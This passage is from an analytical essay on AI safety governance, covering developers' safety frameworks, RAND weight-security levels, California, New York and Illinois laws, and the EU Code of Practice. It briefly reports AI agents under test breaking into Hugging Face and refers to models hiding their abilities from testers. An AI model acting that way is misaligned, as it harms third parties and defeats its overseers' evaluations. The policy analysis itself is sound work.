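Comply or explain lets a firm use another method or do less than a provision asks, provided that the firm says so and gives a reason. An equivalence clause, which is easily confused with it, lets a firm use another method only if the firm shows that it achieves the same result. Version 4.0 of the payment card standard lets businesses replace many of its controls on this condition, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar clause for security measures.

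Rolls-Royce would probably have passed either test. Under the code, whoever chairs the committee on directors' pay should first have served on such a committee for at least 12 months. When the chair left at the end of 2019, Rolls-Royce promoted Irene Dorner, who had been a member for five months. It explained that she had attended six of the committee's meetings since joining the board, spent four years on the audit committee, which gave her insight into the performance targets behind directors' pay, and run human resources for 55,000 unionised staff at the bank HSBC. The company was arguing that she already had the experience the 12 months were meant to provide.

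BBA would have failed the equivalence test because it had no senior independent director and nothing in the role's place, only a good reason for waiting. An equivalence clause would have forced it to appoint someone at once, perhaps a director who had barely met the others. Such a delay is a small matter for a board, but where a missing measure could kill people, a good reason for waiting does not protect anyone in the meantime. A safety code therefore needs the equivalence clause for its essential measures and can keep the right to explain for the rest.

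## AI developers' own safety tiers and the American state laws, 2023 to 2026

The companies that build frontier AI wrote their first safety codes before any law required them, and no regulator was responsible for judging departures from them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 companies that have adopted such frameworks since Anthropic did.

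Under the hazard tiers in AI developers' safety frameworks, a company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests new models for it, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has it. The company runs the tests, chooses the safeguards and can rewrite the thresholds that trigger them, whereas a laboratory that handles Ebola can't decide for itself that the virus is harmless.

### From a test to a safeguard

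The threshold that has triggered the most safeguards so far concerns biological weapons. At Anthropic it worked like this in May 2025:

1. The threshold was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic harm.
2. Anthropic asked volunteers to write plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those who used its new model, Claude Opus 4, scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet.
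3. Anthropic could not tell from this whether the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule it out.
4. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, it could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the threshold or if a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), was in place. It chose to apply ASL-3.

The most important of these safeguards are classifiers, separate AI programs that check questions and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also limits who may use the model without classifiers, pays outsiders to find ways around them, reviews conversations afterwards and protects the model against theft.

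OpenAI has a similar threshold, called High capability in biology. In July 2025 it applied the safeguards for that level to its ChatGPT agent, without definitive evidence that the model had reached it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and during development for a model at the next level, Critical. Management makes the decisions after an internal advisory group gives its recommendations. Google DeepMind sets an alert some distance below each threshold to get early warning that a model is approaching it. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the biological alert in August 2025, and Google added safeguards while it continued testing.

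All three companies therefore acted before they were sure, as a cautious regulator would have wanted. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with forcing it to develop better classifiers, and reports that some other companies have since built similar ones. This is the company's account of its own success, and fear of a scandal could have had the same effect. But the policy at least set when the work had to be finished.

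### RAND's five security levels

Anyone who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards against dangerous answers. In May 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts protection into five levels according to the kind of attacker a company could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of the attacker |
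|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A few days and $1,000 |
| 2 | A capable professional hacker | A few weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months and $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred experts, a year and $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | A thousand experts, several years and $1 billion |

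RAND also describes example measures for each level, but the level itself is a goal, so a company at level 3 must improve its defences if better tools let a criminal gang do more with the same money. Such a goal is hard to check, because it is easier for a company to show which measures it has installed than to show that they would have stopped a foreign intelligence service.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended security level 2 for a model that could help with biological weapons and level 4 for one that could automate AI research. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was not meant to stop the most capable states. In the month it first applied the standard, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal a model. It argued that this made little difference, since an attacker seeking a biological weapon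 would be more likely to trick the public version of the model than to steal the weights.

### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic's first policy prescribed many details, including fixed tests and lists of controls. The October 2024 version set the required level of protection but left open how to meet it, because Anthropic had found that specific methods went out of date. It also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

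Some of the other changes made the policy easier to comply with. Anthropic (2026) lists its shortfalls in the first year, including a round of tests it finished three days after the three-month limit. The new version extended the limit to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one.

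Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change. But a company that writes its own rules notices sooner when a rule is a nuisance than when it is too lax. Anthropic's board had to approve the policy, in consultation with a trust meant to represent the company's public mission, and nobody outside the company could refuse a revision.

### The end of the pause pledge

Until 2026 Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell short. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

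Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests were too ambiguous to prove to others that a model had crossed a threshold. The political climate favoured growth over regulation. And one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels, since RAND considers its level 5 currently unattainable without help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

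Its main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one pauses while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. An invented example shows what this argument depends on. Three companies each serve a third of the market. Each third adds 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe if its supplier has weak safeguards, 1 point if they are decent and half a point if they are strong. One company has decent safeguards and the other two have weak ones.

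| What the careful company does | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Carries on | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5% |
| Pauses, and its customers move to the other two | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6% |
| Pauses, and governments respond by requiring strong safeguards of everyone | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5% |

With these figures, pausing reduces the expected risk only if the chance of the government response is above 22%. If the customers waited, the total would fall to 4% and pausing would be right whatever the chance of a government response. Williams and Freund think a real pause could have moved others, because it would have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously. After watching American politics for two and a half years, Anthropic evidently thinks this is less likely than they do.

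The old pledge also had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had therefore doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they accept that it let people believe the pledge was firm. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that many people had relied on the broken promises when making important decisions. This complaint is serious because a voluntary standard has little force unless people believe the company will keep to it.

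Williams and Freund came to see version 3.0 more favourably, partly because a trigger with burdensome consequences discourages a company from admitting that it has reached the trigger. Soviet factory managers held back output in a similar way, though the company would be holding back a judgement about its own model. Anthropic faced such a judgement in early 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of a junior researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests no longer distinguished between models, because the models did too well on them. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

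### What replaced it

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections, while security of about RAND level 4 is now only a recommendation for the industry. The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and maintains a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

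Anthropic reports good progress on the goals. It had planned to build, by January 2027, an automated system that finds ways around its biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October 2026. As with Japan's Top Runner targets, an early finish may only mean that the goal was modest. Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident of success, which is some evidence that the goal was not modest, but it also judged the result itself.

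Three clauses connect Anthropic's conduct to that of its competitors:

- If it is clearly ahead with a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained.
- If all the companies with such models have strong safeguards, it will match them, and delay until it can.
- If any competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at comparable cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

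The last clause is a ratchet that copies the best performer, as Top Runner does, and it could raise standards across the industry if others adopted it. But Japanese officials could test competing refrigerators, while AI companies keep many of their safeguards secret. A commitment to "significant effort" is also much weaker than a deadline. The first clause is unlikely to apply often, because leading American developers are frequently only a few months apart.

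The other two companies also reserved the right to react to their rivals. Google DeepMind stated in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Under such clauses, one company's weak safeguards can lead more careful companies to lower their own standards.

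### A threshold that a forecast crossed

Anthropic's revisions to its threshold for automated research show how hard it is to set a tier for an ability nobody has seen before. The original policy had no such threshold. The March 2025 version set one at automating the work of an entry-level researcher and another at dramatically accelerating progress. Version 3.0 kept only a threshold like the second, and Anthropic revised it in April and July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, opens with a list of thresholds that have changed since the previous report.

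Under the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to bring still faster progress. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. At twice that rate, two years' growth happens in one, and the combined effect grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

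In August Anthropic reported an acceleration by a factor of less than 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the policy's example that would mean growth of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold, a difference that no measurement of AI progress can reliably detect. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

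Anthropic said in a stock market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models and did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold. Acting on a forecast is sensible, because the research behind faster progress is already done by the time a benchmark shows it. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence to avoid helping other developers.

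Past this threshold, the policy requires Anthropic to log all critical work on its models, search the logs for threats, conduct ambitious security research and have at least one outside expert review its risk reports. The policy does not require Anthropic to reach RAND level 4.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk and allowed release only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this system with two capability levels, High and Critical, and required safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Apart from that exception, the two versions differ less than they appear to, because both let OpenAI release a dangerous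 model once its safeguards were good enough.

The Critical level became relevant in the summer of 2026. In cyber security it covers, roughly, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In July, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its next model, Astra. It paused some training and internal work while it tightened its controls. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. Two days later it began releasing the model, with the full cyber abilities open only to a small group of testers.

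A Critical rating therefore did not keep the model off the market, and the framework had not guaranteed that it would. The rating did lead to new monitoring, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of that monitoring at about 20%. In August OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the framework, so the same event exposed weaknesses in the old rules and gave the company a chance to choose new ones.

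By November OpenAI was requiring more. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training without live internet access, safety cases, and a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to the public. OpenAI held back the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet these standards.

### Did the bars rise or fall?

The promises and the practice moved in different directions.

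| Subject | What the company promises | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: misuse for known types of biological weapon | Unchanged since May 2025, with a promise not to go below it | Rose in May 2025 and has stayed |
| Anthropic: security against states | Fell in February 2026, from a commitment to a recommendation | Rose in 2026, with isolated computing clusters for its most sensitive models |
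| Anthropic: delaying a model | Fell in February 2026, when the pause pledge went | Rose in late 2026, when it delayed training its next model |
| OpenAI: releasing a dangerous model | Fell in April 2025, with the exception for rivals | Rose in 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra |

Anthropic's delay lasts at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company raised the standards it must meet before training, moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Chief executive Dario Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the decision.

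Nearly everything in the right-hand column comes from the companies, and outsiders have verified only parts of it. If it is accurate, the weaker promises did not act as ceilings, at least in 2026. A promise about a distant tier is burdensome because it binds the company whatever its rivals do, whereas a company can raise its present safeguards when circumstances allow. It can lower them just as freely, and 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company, is a poor guide to how competition will affect safeguards in quieter times.

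Exceeding their promises can also help companies recruit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the employers they rejected which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it. After a few such messages, he claims, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but AI researchers are hard to replace, so their preferences probably matter more to these companies than a certificate would.

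### Who should write the rules?

A public authority could set safety standards instead of leaving companies to write their own. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) place such rules on a scale of specificity, from a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" to a rule that names the exact test to run. For each requirement, a lawmaker should decide how specific it can be at most, and then who should make it specific: the legislature, a regulator, a standards body or the developer.

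They apply this to nine practices:

- safety frameworks of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI have
- testing models for dangerous abilities
- reporting and sharing information about models
- security, including the protection of weights
- channels for reporting vulnerabilities
- labels for AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- checks on training data

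The answer varies by practice, but they generally recommend starting with principles and only a few specific requirements, then turning the principles into rules as knowledge improves. Meanwhile, they want regulators and outside experts to watch closely how developers apply the principles, and governments to urgently hire people who can do this.

Schuett and colleagues base the recommendation on stated assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, that developers know best how to improve those practices but do not share the public's interests, and that a regulator can judge a company's practices better than it can write detailed rules. They accept that more specific rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

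Some of this is out of date. When the paper was written, President Biden's order on AI required reports from developers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Classifiers against biological misuse were still largely experimental in 2024, but several companies have since used them for more than a year, so a law could now reasonably require them by name. The assumption that developers can cope with legal uncertainty still holds, since the state laws described below reserve their main duties for companies with large revenues. Lawmakers have mostly ignored the recommendation about oversight. American states adopted flexible duties but gave hardly anyone the task of deciding whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

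### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this, roughly, as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover, among other subjects, the developer's thresholds, safeguards, security of unreleased weights and use of outside assessors. It must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

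California's Act is a management-based rule. A developer that publishes a framework and ignores it breaks the law, though the Act does not itself set a threshold or a safeguard. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it.

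In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a stronger provision, a goal-based floor that would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators replace much of it with California's approach, and the prohibition was removed. The revised Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates a dedicated office inside the state's financial regulator and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

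Illinois's SB 315 also requires developers to publish a framework, explain how they use standards and best practices, and follow what they have published. It adds an audit, which addresses Williams and Freund's complaint that the companies largely assess themselves, but the audit's value depends on what the auditor checks. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of its policy, which covers only whether the company followed its own procedures. An audit like that would detect that a company had skipped a promised test, but a company whose framework promised very little would still pass.

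### Which duties amount to comply or explain

The closest match to comply-or-explain is SB 53's rule on changing a framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it has to follow its own framework or explain why it rewrote it. Nobody approves the justification, and the law sets no test for a good one. "We have updated the policy to reflect current conditions" might be enough, as Reuters's one-line reason once was under the British code. Anthropic gave a much longer explanation for version 3.0 of its framework.

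The duty on standards is weaker than comply or explain. Unlike British companies, a Californian developer has no list of provisions to report against. It can describe how it "approaches" standards without naming the ones it has rejected or explaining why. If a good standard for frontier AI appears, the duty may push developers to adopt it, because not mentioning a well-known standard would look odd. Lawmakers could strengthen the duty by naming a few standards and requiring developers to give a reason for each one they don't use.

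Making a company's own framework binding also has a drawback, because the state can then punish the company for breaking any promise it adds. OpenAI (2026) responded in May with a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian law and the EU's code of practice, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. The split lets both companies set ambitious goals without risking a fine each time they miss one, but the enforceable document may shrink towards the legal minimum while the better promises stay voluntary. The ban on misleading statements limits this somewhat, since a company can't use the voluntary document to claim protections it doesn't have.

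### Federal attempts to override the states

Developers and their allies in Washington object that fifty states could produce fifty sets of rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that burden AI development.

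None of these steps repealed a state law. An executive order cannot do that by itself, so the task force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law. That is difficult because Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. The accord that the White House signed with six technology companies in September 2026 is voluntary and does not change this.

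Developers are now pressing for a federal law too. Amodei's outline of November 2026 includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and it would let regulators block a release or a training run. Such a law would require far more than any of the three states does. States' power to require still more would depend on how Congress worded the law and, as *Geier* showed for airbags, possibly on regulators' reasons for their rules.

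## The state-of-the-art duty in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2026

Unlike the US Congress, the European Union has passed a general law that covers frontier AI. The AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk, including a duty to test those models using state-of-the-art methods. Since July 2025, a voluntary code of practice has defined "state of the art" for the companies that sign it, and its definition is stricter than the usual reading of the same phrase in the GDPR.

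### From the Act to the Code

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

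The think tank interface explains that lawmakers kept the wording broad so that it would not become obsolete. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to encourage codes of practice that supply the missing detail. Independent experts drafted one over nine months, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

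The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that signatories can use it to show they comply with the AI Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, they can rely on the Code until harmonised standards exist. Following a harmonised standard would then give a company a presumption of conformity, a stronger protection under EU product law. A company that follows neither the Code nor a standard has to prove its compliance in some other adequate way. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

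By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Meta was not among them. The Code's definitions bind only signatories, and the Act does not define "state of the art" for anyone else. A company that has not signed can therefore argue for a weaker meaning, though the AI Office may still judge it against the Code.

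### Three definitions

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, including its glossary. "Best practice" means the methods "accepted amongst providers" of the models the chapter covers as the best at the time for assessing and reducing systemic risk. "State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". "Appropriate" means "suitable and necessary" for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer still.

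Suppose that every large developer gives its model a virology quiz to check whether it could help to make a biological weapon. The quiz is best practice. If a university group then shows that quiz scores are misleading and that it learns more by watching volunteers attempt laboratory steps with the model's help, its trial is part of the state of the art. Measuring the danger directly from the numbers inside the model would be newer still, and would count as appropriate if it worked.

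The table compares the Code's terms, and one other definition the Commission uses, with the three levels that German lawyers took from the Kalkar judgment.

| Term | Test | Nearest German level |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice (Code) | Providers of the most capable models accept it as best | Generally accepted rules of technology |
| State of the art (Code) | At the forefront of research, governance and technology | Between state of the art and state of science and technology |
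| Appropriate (Code) | Suitable and necessary for managing the risk | None; it depends on the risk |
| State of the art (Commission's request for AI standards) | Technically developed and accepted as good practice | Between generally accepted rules and state of the art |

The Code draws best practice from a much smaller group than German courts do, because its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. But its "state of the art" is stricter than the German phrase of the same name, because it includes research at the forefront, which may not have worked anywhere yet. The Code also contains a milder version of the German duty to refuse a reactor licence. Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they judge this themselves.

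The last row could matter a great deal later. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks and remedies, quotes the definition that the Commission gave to the European standards bodies. It defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability that is "accepted as good practice in technology" and need not include research "still in an experimental stage". The catalogue labels some of its remedies experimental. These would fall outside the Commission's definition but could be at the forefront in the Code's sense. If a future standard for general-purpose models used the Commission's definition, companies would get stronger legal protection for doing less than the Code requires.

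Before the Act passed, *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticised the Commission's wording as vague "to the point of being circular", because it does not settle whether standards must follow the state of the art or themselves determine it. The article also doubts that the phrase requires the highest precaution that is technically feasible. The Code largely answers this doubt by referring to the forefront, but it leaves the circularity unresolved because it does not name anyone to decide where the forefront lies.

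### Where the chapter requires the state of the art

The chapter attaches the words "state-of-the-art", mostly preceded by "at least", to these items:

- the company's safety framework, both when it adopts one and after each update
- the evaluations it runs on a model
- its methods for working out how a risk could lead to harm
- its methods for estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be
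- its techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, and for catching a model that hides its abilities from testers
- its techniques for testing whether safeguards work
- the quick benchmarks it uses to compare a new model with an older one

Apart from the framework, every item concerns finding out how dangerous a model is. For safeguards, the chapter requires only "appropriate" measures, and for security only an "adequate" level of protection. But in one of the chapter's recitals (introductory statements that guide its interpretation), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

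Treating tests and safeguards differently makes some sense. A company can judge a safeguard by whether it reduces the risk enough, so an old filter that blocks every dangerous answer is good enough, while an old test may miss the danger. But a company could then comply with excellent tests and mediocre safeguards, as long as the remaining risk is acceptable by its own criteria.

### What raises the bar

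Signatories must reassess their frameworks every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if a serious incident or other evidence suggests that the framework no longer works. They must check whether the framework suits both current risks and those expected over the next 12 months, and list every time they failed to follow it. Each update includes a changelog explaining what changed and why. The British safety codes discussed earlier have no such deadline for review. But each company does its own assessment, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy, so a yearly review can also lead a company to relax its requirements.

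Companies must also update a model's report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for its safety has been materially undermined. The chapter gives better evaluation methods as one example. For their most capable models, they must in any case send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

For each of four named risks (biological and similar weapons, loss of human control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation), the chapter also requires a signatory to define measurable levels of danger, including at least one that its model has not reached. The signatory must outline the safeguards each level would need and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far. Anthropic dropped a similar promise from its own policy in March 2025. The Code's requirement is useful because a company at the top of its own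 scale would otherwise have nothing to prepare for. But the company chooses where to put the next level, and can set it so far away that it requires no work for years.

For security, the chapter lists both objectives and measures. A signatory may leave out a listed measure only if it achieves the same objective in another way, and it must justify the substitute in its report on the model. For example, one objective is to stop people copying model weights to devices the company does not control. The listed measure is to manage access and raise an alert when somebody tries. A company that kept its weights on machines with no outside connection and no usable ports could argue that its method was better than the listed measure. The equivalence clause would let it make that case without waiting for a revision of the Code.

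The Code's Safety and Security chapter offers signatories little reward for advancing the field. Under one recital, if a company shows that it can achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, others should recognise the innovation as advancing the state of the art and consider adopting it. The company does not receive a better grade, a lower fee or lighter supervision in return. Signatories must also record why they relied on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer method. This resembles comply or explain, except that the AI Office sees the reasons only if it asks for them, and the public does not see them.

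Finally, the Code itself needs review. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, the experts who chaired the drafting asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, and for emergency updates in very rare cases. The Act requires the AI Office only to encourage the review and adaptation of codes as appropriate. In September 2026 the Commission's page on the Code described a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently, but it announced no review. The lists of security measures and the chapter's description of an attacker cannot keep up with technology without a review, though the wording about the forefront can.

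### What may lower or freeze it

The largest relief is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference has to be one that the company knows well, usually its own. It must either have been through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The new model then qualifies if three conditions hold:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
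2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from small differences that add no material risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies needs no independent outside evaluators, and the company can skip the six-monthly updates and the public summary. The exemption saves effort where little has changed. However, it also treats models from before July 2025 as safe references unless there are reasonable grounds to think otherwise, although they never went through the Code's assessment. American air pollution law rested on a similar assumption about old power stations.

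Another risk is that small differences between models can add up. Suppose a company's model scores 60 on a benchmark and the company considers one point a minor difference. A successor scoring 61 qualifies, and it can probably serve as the next reference once the AI Office has its report. After five such releases, the company's model scores 65, and no outside evaluator has examined any of the five. The third condition should prevent this, but only if the company compares the latest model with the first, not just with the previous one.

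Security has its own exemption, under which a company does not have to protect a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain nothing by stealing the weaker model. But the exemption grows whenever somebody publishes the weights of a stronger model, so the least cautious developer in effect sets the level below which theft no longer matters. The chapter also does not explain how to compare two models when one is weaker overall but better at, say, chemistry. A company that used the exemption for such a model could leave the ability that most needs protecting open to theft. Most companies will guard their weights anyway, because the weights are commercially valuable.

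Each signatory must name the attackers its security should stop, including at least outsiders who do not work for a state. The glossary describes these outsiders as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with good equipment but no prior access. This is close to level 3 on RAND's scale. Fixing the sum helps because companies must improve their defences as cheaper tools let the same million buy a stronger attack. But the description counts people, and ten people may now command hundreds of AI agents, so it is unclear whether such a group still fits. The minimum leaves out foreign intelligence services unless the company expects them to attack, so Anthropic could reduce its commitment on state attackers to a recommendation without obviously falling below the minimum.

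The small number of providers is also a problem, because a best practice is whatever a handful of competitors accept. The German car makers who agreed not to clean exhaust better than the law required show that a small group can hold a standard down. The Code seems to have begun close to what companies already did. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared the third draft with companies' own documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. This overlap helped the Code gain acceptance and suggests that it was feasible, but the companies may not have done what they wrote, and the final text differs from the draft. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as "a minimum standard of practice". The requirement to go beyond best practice is meant to keep raising that minimum even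 if the providers are content with it.

### Three providers and one new test

An invented example shows how the duty spreads. Three signatories, Alder, Birch and Cedar, measure how much their models could help someone build a biological weapon. Each has promised stricter safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more. Alder's model scores 42 by the usual method, Birch's 38 and Cedar's 30.

Alder's researchers then find a better way to draw out what a model knows. Retested, Alder's model scores 55.

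| Stage | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Alder knows the method | Must add safeguards, because it knows the score is 55 | Must use the best method known outside Alder; 38 stands | The same; 30 stands |
| Alder publishes it and an outside laboratory reproduces the result | No change | Must reassess its model soon | Can probably keep its result until its next release, then must use the new method |
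| All three use it | Must adopt any better method that appears | The same | The same |

At the second stage, the new method is known outside Alder and is at the forefront of research. Birch knows that the old method understated Alder's result by 13 points. If the same is true for Birch's model, its true score is about 51, and Birch can no longer justify calling the risk acceptable. Birch retests, gets 52 and adds the safeguards. Cedar makes the same calculation and gets 43, still below 50.

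The chapter also requires a safety margin to allow for weaknesses in the tests. With a margin of 15 points, Birch would have treated its score of 38 as 53 and acted before the new method existed. With a margin of 10, it would have treated the score as 48 and done nothing.

Cedar's model also counts as similarly safe to one Cedar released in early 2025, so Cedar's own staff can do the next round of tests. If a retest showed that the older model scored 51 and had too few safeguards, that model would no longer be a safe reference, and Cedar would have six months to find another or accept the full set of duties.

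In the third stage, all the providers accept the new method as the best one, so it becomes best practice. The state of the art by definition goes beyond best practice, so on a literal reading the method required last year is no longer enough, even if nobody has invented a better one. The sensible reading is that providers must use the best method available, and that the duty tightens again only when a better one appears.

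Suppose the stricter safeguards cost €20 million a year. While the method stays secret, only Alder pays this, so it has a good reason to publish and make Birch pay too. But if Alder had never looked for a better test, neither company would have paid anything. A company that expects its own model to fail a better test therefore has a reason not to invent one, which is a form of the ratchet effect. The Code cannot require a method that does not exist, but it does require open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which limits how far a company can avoid looking. Universities and public institutes don't pay for the safeguards, so they don't have the same reason to avoid inventing better tests.

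The example also assumes that all three companies set their thresholds at 50. A duty to use the best measurement does not set the level of acceptable danger, so Birch could have chosen 60, justified it in its framework and owed no new safeguards at 52.

### Who decides where the forefront is

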